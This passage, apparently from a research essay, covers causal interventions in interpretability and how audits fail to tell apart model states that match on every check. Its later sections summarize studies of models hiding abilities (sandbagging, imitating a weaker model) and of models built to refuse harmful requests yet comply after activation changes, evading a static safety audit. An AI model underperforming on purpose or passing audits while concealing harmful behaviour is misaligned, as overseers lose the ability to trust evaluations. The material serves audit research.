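Take two small networks that each copy their input x into two hidden units, a and b. One network outputs a and the other outputs b. For every x, the networks have the same hidden values and the same output. If a researcher sets b to 5 in both networks while x is 1, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 5. In networks this small, the researcher could also find the difference by reading the weights, but this is rarely practical in a large model. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about concepts in text: testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires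 cases in which one changes and the other does not.

### An interchange test, step by step

An interchange test checks a claim about what a part of the activation state stores. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes this with "Mary", and gives the same answer if the prompt starts with "John and Mary". Earlier work by Kevin Wang and others suggests that the model detects whether the repeated name came first or second, and that attention heads in later layers use this position signal to copy the other name. Suppose the claim is that one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 carries the signal.

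1. The researcher works out what the claim predicts. In the "Mary and John" sentence, the repeated name comes second, so the signal tells later heads to copy the first name. With this signal in the "John and Mary" sentence, the model should answer "John".
2. The researcher runs the "Mary and John" sentence, called the source, and saves its activation at the last token.
3. The researcher runs the "John and Mary" sentence, called the target, up to the same layer.
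4. The researcher replaces the target activation's component along the chosen direction v with the component from the source, just as when patching along a probe's direction.

5. The model finishes the run, and the researcher compares its answer with the prediction.

The model answers "Mary" in both normal runs, so the answer "John" would be good evidence for the claim. If the claim is right, the two states are functional aliases relative to a probe that reads only the most likely name. Setting the signal to "second" in both states leaves the answer at "Mary" in one and changes it to "John" in the other.

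Researchers usually don't know the direction v beforehand, so they train it on many such swaps using *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which is also used to train the alignment maps that test for causal abstraction. The training depends only on the model's outputs, so it may find a direction that produces the right answer in a way the model normally doesn't.

### A patch through an unused pathway

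Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three hidden units, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher wants the network to treat the input 1 as if it were 5. Copying h₃ from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. But patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5 (2 × 2 + 1). This patch works because h₁ differs between the two runs and h₂ affects the output. Patching either one alone would leave the output unchanged. Concluding from such a patch that the network stores its input along v is what Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion.

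The same effect can occur in transformers. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream, so its hidden activations can change along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting its output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. According to Wang's work, this MLP contributes little to the name task. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it.

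| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

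Most of the MLP direction's effect comes from a part that cannot affect the output by itself. Copying the whole MLP activation, including this direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in the corresponding tests. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original MLP direction. The effect therefore doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

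They found the same pattern in patches that make GPT-2 XL state a false location for a landmark. They also showed that ROME, which edits facts in a model's weights, is nearly equivalent to such a patch in layers 20 to 35. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect on the next layer, so even a good direction will usually include some of this variation.

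For example, they apply the test from the third row of the table to h₃, the good direction in the three-unit network. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so the test would reject h₃. But this result depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length, and Makelov and colleagues patch along vectors of length 1. A direct calculation with the rescaled vector gives 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse.

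The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, and without rescaling it fails with an output of 2.6. The test therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network, with or without rescaling, because the output is a single number, which only one direction can change. The test is more informative for GPT-2 Small's MLP, where 768 dimensions can affect the output.

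Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% too low to count as finding anything, since the model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They point out that, on the measure Makelov and colleagues use, a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%, even though the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues prefer this measure because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three components of this strength together would change it. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

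The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching the residual-stream direction produced the predicted answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP direction. A researcher who required a high success rate would not have been misled in this task. The groups disagree about what the weak MLP effect means. The MLP might contain two signals about the position that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, partly because such directions should exist in almost every MLP between the heads that send the signal and those that read it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites a conference version of their paper with an additional author, Atticus Geiger, who also signed the reply.

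Wu and colleagues also claim that interchange interventions always stay within the activations that inputs can produce, but their own example contradicts this. Every input to the three-unit network gives activations of the form (x, 0, x), but neither the misleading patch (3, 2, 1) nor the good patch (1, 0, 5) has this form.

### States that no input produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) investigates how often patches leave the natural range of activations. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. The only convex shapes that always avoid this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

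Grant and colleagues then compared natural and altered activations in language models for three methods: adding the difference between two averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. With every method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The researchers stress that this does not make the methods invalid.

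A patch that pushes activations outside their natural range does not undermine a claim about the output if later layers ignore the change. It is also harmless to such a claim if the patch changes a value from 2 to 7 and later layers use only the value's sign. The same change may still matter for a claim about individual units.

A patch can be misleading if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive in natural runs but affects the output after the patch. One of their examples has three units, each of which outputs 0 when its sum is negative:

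u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network predicts class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive and class B otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the A average minus the B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises u₃ to 0.5 and leaves u₁ and u₂ at 0, so the network predicts A only because of u₃, which is 0 in all four natural states.

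Grant and colleagues attribute the effect of this patch to the hidden pathway in general, but the second B state changes class through u₁, which a natural A state also uses. They also report that the effect disappears if one moves the patched states to the nearest point between the natural A states. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network classifies it as B. Moving a patched state closer to natural ones can therefore produce another unnatural state, so the effect's disappearance is weak evidence about its cause.

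An intervention can affect a network's behavior in ways that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. The patched state leads to class A if c is below 0.75 and to class C if c is above 0.75, whereas no natural state leads to class C until c exceeds 1.25. The patched state and the natural state it was meant to imitate, (1, 0, 1, 0), are therefore functional aliases relative to the predicted class at c = 0. Changing c to 0.9 separates them, because only the patched state then leads to class C.

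As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the alignment map. For each patch, they average natural activations in which the variables have the values the patched state should have. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched state and this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. In a small artificial task, the penalty reduced the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting maps also worked better on classes outside their training data. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless changes from misleading ones, and that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is smaller.

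### Planting pathways on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance is the right warning sign. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention can activate them. Switching the pathways off shows whether a successful patch depended on them.

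Two common measures of distance from natural activations failed to identify the patches that depended on a planted pathway. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", their AUROCs were between 0.21 and 0.46, so these patches tended to be closer to natural states than the other successful ones. Reducing the distance at the patched layer, as Grant and colleagues do, may therefore leave such patches in place. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, labels a distant patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. But a patch that works through the model's normal mechanism should also have a large effect, so the label can't distinguish it from a pernicious one.

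Liu and Chen propose checking later layers instead, by repeating the patched run while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If the preference for the answer mostly disappears, the patch depended on unusual activity. The test worked well when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

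DAS is especially likely to find such pathways because it searches for anything that produces the required output. In the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways that the neuron test can detect. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on unusual activity in individual neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of DAS's successes in a verb-agreement task depended on unusual activity when Liu and Chen prevented it from using the directions they believed carried the real signal.

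Hidden pathways therefore seem rare in ordinary patches on the smaller models, though the test may miss some. Liu and Chen also patched only the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as safer, so the low rates do not measure how often patches inside MLPs are misleading.

### Moving states between models

Interventions can also test whether two models do a task in the same way. In *model stitching*, researchers train a map that converts one model's activations into activations a second model can use, then check whether the second model gives the same answers as the first. Grant (2025) explains in *Model Alignment Search* why success is weak evidence. The map may use information that the first model ignores, and it only needs to produce a few activations that lead to the right answers. Researchers have even stitched together networks trained on quite different tasks.

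Model Alignment Search requires transfer in both directions. It learns a rotation for each model into shared coordinates, some of which should hold a chosen variable. Grant's main examples are small networks that are shown a number of objects and must then produce the same number of response tokens. Suppose model A has been shown three objects and model B seven. The researcher replaces A's count coordinates with B's, leaves the rest of A's state unchanged and converts the result back into A's activations. Model A should now produce seven responses. With the same rotations, copying A's count into B should make B produce three, and swaps within each model should also work. Ten models need only ten rotations, whereas stitching every pair in both directions would take 90 maps.

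Grant reports that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on their task. The method also reveals toxicity in small DeepSeek models trained to be toxic or non-toxic. It can help even when a researcher can record one system but not intervene on it, as is often true of brains. Grant introduced a penalty for such comparisons, and Grant and colleagues later used it to keep patched states close to natural ones.

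A successful transfer is evidence only about the chosen variable on the tested inputs. Two models could exchange counts perfectly even if one had a stored exception for a prompt that nobody tried. The transferred states may also fall outside the range the model normally produces and activate hidden pathways. A failed transfer is ambiguous because Grant allows only rotations with a uniform change of scale. The linear networks with hidden vectors h and Qh compute the same function, but if Q stretches some directions more than others, no map of this kind matches their hidden vectors exactly.

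### Whether to stay within natural states

Replacing only whole activations at one layer puts a natural state in that layer, but may miss the future that separates two states. The network that outputs a and the one that outputs b would behave identically in every such test, because a and b are equal in all natural states. Changing b alone separates them, but a similar intervention on the three-unit network produces an effect that never occurs in normal use. Setting h₂ to 2 raises the output by 4, although no input changes h₂.

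The better choice depends on the claim. A patch that works only through unusual activity doesn't support a claim about how a model processes ordinary text. But a hidden pathway may matter for claims about what the model might do after further training, pruning or steering, or on deliberately strange inputs, because any of these could activate it. Makelov and colleagues make a related distinction for editing facts. Someone editing a fact can use a dormant pathway, since the aim is to change the model, but should not conclude that the edited layer stored the fact.

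When an unnatural intervention separates two states, the researcher can look for an input with the same effect. If one exists, the states are also aliases relative to ordinary text. A failed search doesn't settle the question, because the researcher may have missed the right input.

### Controls

Any large enough disturbance will change a model's output. A *matched random control* repeats the intervention at the same layer, position and strength, but in random directions. Suppose a patch changes 40% of the answers. If random patches of the same size change 2%, the direction matters, but if they change 38%, the patch may just have damaged the computation. This control exposed the weakness of steering towards "Parallel" in the study of engineering sketches.

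The random changes should resemble natural variation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction chosen uniformly at random may have little effect because later layers are insensitive to most of it. The researcher can instead take the difference between the activations for two unrelated inputs and scale it to the right length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends control interventions that patch unrelated states, together with tests on new kinds of prompts. Both states should receive the same random changes. If the random changes separate the states as easily as the chosen intervention does, the intervention's result is poor evidence about the variable the researcher had in mind.

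Because DAS selects a direction for its effect, a fair control also has to come from a search, not be a random direction. The control search should use the same training, but under conditions where it shouldn't find the real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues searched an MLP with random weights, and Liu and Chen excluded the directions that carry the real signal. If the control search still succeeds, success in the original experiment is weak evidence. A swap between two inputs with the same value of the variable is also useful, because it should leave the answer unchanged.

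Other checks do not depend on the patched output. Makelov and colleagues compared their residual-stream direction with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to. The cosine between the two was about 0.78, compared with roughly 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that later heads read the direction in normal runs. To detect changes that appear only in some contexts, Grant and colleagues recommend repeating the intervention in different contexts, though they note that testing every context is infeasible.

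## Whether a finite set of checks can rule out aliases

Every audit ends after a finite number of checks. An auditor who finds no sign of some harmful behaviour may want to conclude that the model does not have it. The definition of functional aliases gives an argument against drawing this conclusion from the readings alone:

1. The auditor's verdict depends on the state only through the readings.
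2. Two states with equal readings therefore get the same verdict.
3. Some states with equal readings differ in behaviour that matters to the auditor.

Those readings therefore cannot certify that the behaviour is absent, because a verdict of "absent" for both states in such a pair would be wrong for one of them.

The readings can include answers to test questions and the results of interventions. If the auditor tries a possible future and records what happens, that result is also a reading. A longer list of readings may separate pairs of states that matched on a shorter one, but the argument still applies to any pairs that match on the longer list.

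A finite set of checks can rule out aliases in some systems. An audit is inconclusive when the auditor's readings fit both a safe state and a harmful one. Suppose a probe returns "high" or "low", and the states that read "high" include both kinds, but every state that reads "low" is safe. A reading of "low" would then certify safety, even though the probe has aliases among the states that read "high". In the coin-tossing network, the numbers of heads and tosses determine every later prediction, so an auditor who reads both can rule out aliases.

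### Moore's bound

Edward Moore proved in 1956 that a finite set of checks can rule out aliases in finite-state machines. *Automata & Sequential Machines, A Survey* (Chang, 1963) describes his model as a machine with finitely many states, inputs and outputs, in which the current state and input determine the next state and the output depends only on the state. If such a machine has n states and some input sequence can distinguish two of them, then a sequence of at most n − 1 inputs can also distinguish them.

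The proof groups states that give the same outputs for every sequence of up to m inputs, and then increases m. If the groups for m and m + 1 inputs are identical, they stay the same for all larger m. This is because, after any input, two states that agree for m + 1 inputs lead to two states that agree for m, and therefore for m + 1, so the original two agree for m + 2. Each step before that point adds at least one group. Unless all the states behave alike, there are at least two groups at the start and never more than n, so at most n − 2 steps can add groups. The five-state lock needs exactly three digits for its hardest pair because its display is visible before anyone enters a digit. In machines that show nothing until the first input, the limit is n − 1.

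Grouping also takes much less work than trying every sequence. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) first gives a cruder limit of n² inputs, and points out that trying every sequence of that length would be a terrible method. With five states and ten possible inputs, there are 10²⁵ sequences. According to *Minimal separating sequences for all pairs of states*, Moore's method takes time proportional to mn, where m is now the number of transitions between states, and a newer method takes time proportional to m log n. Both methods need a complete table of the transitions.

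A tester who can only compare a sealed machine with its design must assume a limit on the machine's number of states. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) reports that if the machine has no more states than the design and the tester can reset it reliably, a test sequence whose length grows with pn³ is enough, where p is the number of possible inputs and n is the number of states in the design. If the machine may have extra states, the length grows exponentially with their number. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) finds the same exponential growth in its own sets of tests.

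This growth occurs because extra states can let a machine recognize a hidden code. Suppose the design has one state and always displays "closed". A machine with six extra states could look the same until someone enters a particular six-digit code, and the tester may have to try a million codes to find it. With twelve extra states, the code could have twelve digits, and the tester may have to try a million million.

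Another way to limit the possibilities is to list them. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) defines a *fingerprint* for a set of machines as a set of input sequences that tells apart any two of them that behave differently. For N machines, N − 1 well-chosen sequences are always enough, because each can split at least one group of machines not yet told apart. Finding the smallest set can be much harder. Turker, Hierons and Jourdan prove in *Minimizing characterizing sets* (2021) that deciding whether K sequences can separate all the states of one machine is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is efficient for every large case. A fingerprint works only for the machines on the list. An auditor could use one to identify which of ten known versions of a model is running, but an eleventh version might match one of the ten on every sequence.

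### Counting states and inputs in a language model

A language model with a fixed limit on text length is also a finite machine, because a computer stores each activation with a fixed number of bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. If each produces a different activation state, Moore's bound guarantees only that two states that behave differently can be told apart by some text of at most about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ tokens. No model accepts a text nearly that long, so the bound doesn't reduce the number of texts an auditor would have to try.

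An auditor also can't test every short future. There are 10⁵⁰ ten-token continuations, and testing a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³³ years. The auditor may still find a separating future quickly. In the coin experiments, sixteen new tosses were enough because Li and colleagues knew what kind of difference to look for.

Counting can also prove that matching states exist. *AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) considers an observer who records at most R bits at each step a system takes. After t steps, there are at most 2^(Rt) possible records. If the number of possible hidden states grows at least as fast as 2^((R+δ)t), for some δ above zero, two of them must eventually share a record. With R = 10 and δ = 1, there would be on average at least 2¹⁰⁰ hidden states per record after 100 steps. The result depends on hidden states multiplying this fast, and it does not show that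 states with the same record ever behave differently.

A language model that can repeat any 500-digit number from earlier in its text has functional aliases relative to every set of 100 probes that each return a 16-bit number, whether the probes are linear or not. The probes have at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸², combinations of readings, but there are 10⁵⁰⁰ 500-digit numbers, counting those that start with zeros. At least two of these numbers must therefore leave the model in states with identical readings on all 100 probes. The two states still behave differently, because the model gives a different answer from each when asked to repeat the number.

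These aliases are harmless because they differ only in which number the model repeats. The argument against certification requires two states that pass the same checks but differ in something the auditor cares about, and counting does not guarantee that such a pair exists.

### Undecidable for programs, infeasible for networks

Two computer programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. For any program M, we can write a second program, Q, that receives a number k, runs M for k steps, and outputs 1 if M has finished and 0 if it has not. Q outputs 0 for every k if and only if M never finishes, so a general procedure for checking equivalence could determine whether M ever finishes by comparing Q with a program that always outputs 0. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

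This proof does not apply to a network with fixed precision and a fixed limit on text length. Each forward pass ends after a known number of operations, and the list of possible inputs is finite, so someone could in principle run both networks on every input and compare the results. In practice, the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts are too many to run. A model that works in a loop and can write to unlimited external storage would be closer to the general case, although real storage is always limited.

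A tester can establish that two networks are equivalent without trying every input. The function ŷ = W₂W₁x depends only on the product of the two matrices, so two linear networks behave the same on every input if these products are equal. If a network has 1,000 inputs and the tester knows that it is linear, 1,000 tests determine the whole function, each setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0. If the network might also contain a nonlinear neuron that is active only for some other combination of inputs, the same tests could miss that neuron. The guarantee therefore also requires knowledge of how the network is built, and nobody has comparable knowledge of large language models.

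### What an evaluator can certify

Mahran's partition theory, a single-author preprint from October 2026, covers both the model under test and the evaluator, which is the person or model that grades the answers. Either may treat two different inputs as the same, and Mahran works out what the evaluator can conclude when the two do this for different pairs of inputs.

In Mahran's worked example, each item is a solution to a problem, with reasoning that is either valid or flawed and a final answer from 0 to 9. That makes twenty items. A judge reads only the final answer, and so confuses each valid solution with the flawed one that has the same answer. In the *echo test*, the judge sends an item and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge as what it sent. Three models take the test:

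| Model | What it reads | How it replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reasoning and answer | A valid solution with the same answer | Passes all 20 items |
| B | Answer only | A valid solution with the same answer | Passes all 20 items |
| C | Answer only, but sees every 8 as a 3 | The same reply to an 8 as to a 3 | Fails on 3s or 8s |

The judge cannot tell A from B. If A would use its information about the reasoning when asked a different question, A and B are functional aliases relative to this test. The judge can detect C's weakness, because C has to respond to an 8 and a 3 in the same way, and no single reply would look right to the judge for both digits.

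Mahran proves the general version. A model that separates every pair of inputs the evaluator separates can pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every item has an acceptable reply. A model that confuses a pair the evaluator separates will fail the echo test once the evaluator has tried both items. Passing therefore sets only a lower limit on what a model can distinguish. An overseer who took failure as a sign of hidden ability would flag C, which is actually weak, and miss A, which may have hidden abilities.

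Suppose we add a second judge that reads only the reasoning. Together the two judges can separate all twenty items, so A can now show that it reads the reasoning. But if A keeps replying with valid solutions, it fails on all ten flawed items, exactly as B does, and the judges still can't tell whether a model that fails is weak or hiding its ability. Mahran proves that if one model exactly imitates a weaker one, no behavioural test of the unchanged model can expose it, however good the evaluator is.

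Changing the model may expose an alias. Mahran cites experiments in which Tice and others (2025) added noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, presumably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the models' ability. This does not contradict the theorem, since a model with noisy weights is a different model.

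Similarly, two internal representations must differ if a probe gives different readings for them, but equal readings prove that they are the same only if the probe loses none of their information.

The theory also covers an evaluator with several sources of information, one of which the model controls. If the evaluator checks that the sources agree, the model can hide only differences that don't show up in any other source. For example, suppose a model writes a report on each solution, and a log it can't alter records the final answer. The model could report flawed reasoning as valid without being caught, but a false report of the answer would conflict with the log. The result assumes that the other sources stay accurate whatever the model does to the one it controls. A model's written reasoning and its answer may not meet this condition, because both come from one computation, and altering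 the reasoning can change the answer.

### The assumptions behind the theory

Mahran assumes that a model's reply depends only on the current input, so no state carries over from one test to the next. A bare language model meets this condition if the tester starts a new conversation each time. The assumption fails for a model that keeps notes between tests, which could behave well for a thousand tests and differently in the next. An evaluator could count the whole history as a single input, but would then have many more possible inputs to consider.

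A model like C is no longer guaranteed to fail if its replies are random. Suppose it draws its replies to a 3 and an 8 from the same distribution. If a reply looks like a 3 with probability a, it looks like an 8 with probability at most 1 − a, so the chance of passing both items is at most a(1 − a), which is at most 1/4. If the evaluator repeats each item m times and the replies are independent, the chance of passing every time is at most 1/4ᵐ, which is less than 0.1% for five repetitions.

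Other assumptions limit what the theory can predict about real models. The lower limit on ability holds only if the evaluator tests every item, and Mahran does not calculate how many tests it would take to find a pair that a model confuses. The proof that a capable model can imitate a weaker one shows only that suitable replies exist. The model may be unable to compute those replies, may lack information about how the evaluator sees them, or may have no tendency to hide anything.

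The theorems follow fairly directly from their definitions, so the main question is how well those definitions fit real evaluations. Mahran reports no new experiments, but he reinterprets published ones and makes predictions that others could test. For example, he predicts that if a model still conceals its abilities after attempts to draw them out, further attempts should not make the concealment easier to detect, but a better evaluator might.

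### Objections

**Harmful aliases may be rare.** Two states that match on every check but differ in a harmful way might exist without ever occurring in practice. This is a good reason not to conclude from the argument that audits are worthless. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from ordinary use and finds no harmful behaviour. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such conversations contain it. At a million conversations a day, there could still be nearly 1,000 harmful ones daily. The estimate also depends on future conversations resembling the sample. They won't if users look for the harmful cases on purpose, or if the developer has built a model to pass the audit.

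The argument uses exact equality, but most readings of real states differ at least slightly, so a verdict with a threshold could separate two states whose readings are 0.499 and 0.501. If behaviour never changes by more than L times the change in the readings, then states whose readings agree to within ε can differ in behaviour by at most Lε. But this condition already rules out aliases, because it requires states with equal readings to behave identically. Showing that a network is smooth does not establish this condition, since smoothness limits how fast behaviour changes with the whole state, including the directions that the probes do not read.

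Graded differences are a bigger problem for Mahran's results about what a model can distinguish. He notes that networks store many features in overlapping directions, so a model may distinguish two inputs only weakly and sometimes give them different replies. It is an open question whether his theorems hold in an approximate form.

**The argument applies to any software and to people.** A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and checking them at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. People trust such programs without checking every input because engineers can rely on more than test results. They can read the code and see that it treats all numbers alike. Similarly, an employer can draw on long experience of how others with similar records have behaved, and expects a dishonest employee to have something to lose.

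The objection therefore shows that the argument gives no special reason to distrust neural networks. Auditors can read all of a network's weights, but they usually can't derive from them how the model will treat untested inputs, and experience with one model may not carry over to the next. Knowledge of the training data and methods does help, because it gives auditors reason to consider some states less likely than others. An auditor who relies on this knowledge should say so, since the verdict then depends on it as well as on the readings.

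### Possible and common

One example is enough to show that aliases can exist, but not how often they occur. The copying argument proves in general that they can exist for probes with a limited number of readings, and experiments on trained networks, such as those with coin records and the simulated nerve cell, have found aliases relative to one or two readings. These experiments do not show that any harmful alias would pass the much larger set of checks in a serious audit.

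For the second question, the closest thing to a rate comes from the taxi model, where 64% of the route pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected were aliases relative to a probe for the current intersection. This figure comes from one model, one probe and a test designed to find such failures, so it isn't a sound estimate for conversations with a language model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that measurements of a network often fail to single out one explanation of how it works, partly because networks contain redundant pathways, each of which is enough to produce the same behaviour. Redundancy could create functional aliases. For example, two versions of a model, one with a backup pathway and one without, might give the same answers until someone disables the main pathway. But the paper draws mostly on other researchers' findings and is about competing explanations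 of one network, not pairs of states, so it is weak evidence about how common aliases are.

To estimate directly how common aliases are, a researcher would save states during ordinary use and select pairs that match on a stated set of probes. The researcher would then continue both states in each pair with the same list of futures and count the pairs whose behaviour differs by more than a stated amount. The resulting rate would be a lower limit for those pairs, because a future outside the list might separate more of them. It would also depend on the probes. Pairs that match on one probe are easy to find, but very few pairs of ordinary conversations will match closely on a hundred. The researcher might therefore have to search for or construct matching states, and the rate would then no longer describe ordinary use.

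## Auditing a model before release

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models that match on the kinds of checks an auditor might run before release. The base model in each pair is Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B, all small language models with ordinary safety training. They trained the other, *dissociated* model to refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply after a small change to its activations.

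### The same verdict from a static audit

For the behavioural part of the static audit, Jiang and colleagues gave each model 60 direct harmful requests, 15 jailbreak prompts and 25 harmless prompts, and a classifier judged whether the model had complied with the harmful ones. They also trained a linear probe on the base model's activations to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, and applied it unchanged to the dissociated model.

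They then made changes of limited size to the activations at one middle layer of each model to elicit compliance, and compared these with random changes of the same size. Separately, they fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on harmful examples and recorded how many training steps it took to comply with 80% of test requests.

| Measurement | Gemma: base / dissociated | Llama: base / dissociated | Qwen: base / dissociated |
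|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with direct requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Complied with jailbreak prompts | 7% / 0% | 0% / 33% | 20% / 27% |
| AUROC of the fixed probe | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Complied after a chosen change | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Complied after a random change | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |
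| Same, with harmful data from another source | 20 / 13.3 | 11.7 / 5 | 18.3 / 5 |

The two models in each pair are functional aliases relative to the static audit if the tolerance is wide enough to treat their jailbreak results as equal. The chosen changes to the activations are separating futures. The random changes had little effect, so the dissociated models are not simply fragile. The contrast is weakest for Qwen because its base model complied with nearly half the requests after the chosen changes.

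The dissociated models broke sooner under fine-tuning in every comparison, even with data not used to build them. This result matters less in practice, because even the most resistant base model needed only 25 steps to break. Starting from a dissociated model would therefore save very little effort.

### Another static reading might separate them

Jiang and colleagues show that these particular static checks missed a difference that interventions revealed. This result is narrower than their conclusion that a safety audit has to intervene on the model.

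The jailbreak test was too small to detect much. The dissociated Llama model complied with five of the 15 prompts and its base with none, but a five-to-zero split gives a p-value of only 0.0625. The same rates on 60 prompts would have produced a split of 20 to zero. An automated search for adversarial text succeeded on 13 of 25 requests with the dissociated Llama model and 4 of 25 with its base. More demanding tests that change only the input can therefore reveal the difference, at least for this pair. Jiang and colleagues ran the search on Llama alone and do not claim that prompting is enough to exploit such models in general.

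The probe's task was easy because it read activations averaged over the whole response, and refusals usually differ from harmful answers in their wording. An AUROC of 1.00 on both models shows that both represent the two kinds of response differently, but it gives little information about how close a model is to switching from one to the other.

A different measurement comes close to exposing the dissociated models. For 24 harmful prompts, Jiang and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the prompt and measured how far it lay along the line from the base model's average (0) to an openly harmful model's average (1). At the middle layer, the dissociated models averaged 0.98 to 0.99, even though they then refused. By the final layer, their averages had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.41. The fixed probe did not use the activation at this token.

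Jiang and colleagues say that a static auditor could not use this line, because finding it requires a harmful reference model made by fine-tuning. But the auditor could fine-tune a copy of the base and leave the model under audit unchanged, so reading the audited model's activations would still be a static measurement. Activation patching is also evidence that a probe could find the difference. When the researchers copied middle-layer activations from the dissociated models into the bases, the bases complied with 17% to 55% of requests, compared with 0% to 13% when they received their own activations. The copied activations therefore contain something that leads to compliance and that the fixed probe did not detect.

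Auditors cannot yet rely on the new reading. Nobody has measured how often harmless fine-tuning moves a model along the same line, so the reading's false alarm rate is unknown. It could also miss a model that is just as easy to push into compliance but is not near the harmful reference.

### Five released models

Jiang and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. To look for similar weaknesses in released models, they audited five with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests. Four had safety training, and the fifth, Dolphin, was a control without it. Dolphin complied with 73% of the direct requests.

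For three of the four safety-trained models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3-8B hardened against such interventions), the chosen changes did not reliably produce more compliance than random ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the model's own refusal direction produced compliance on 16 requests, compared with 8 for a random direction (p = 0.008). Changes optimised separately for each prompt did not clearly produce more compliance than their random control on this model (23% against 15%). Dolphin complied with most requests under both chosen and random changes.

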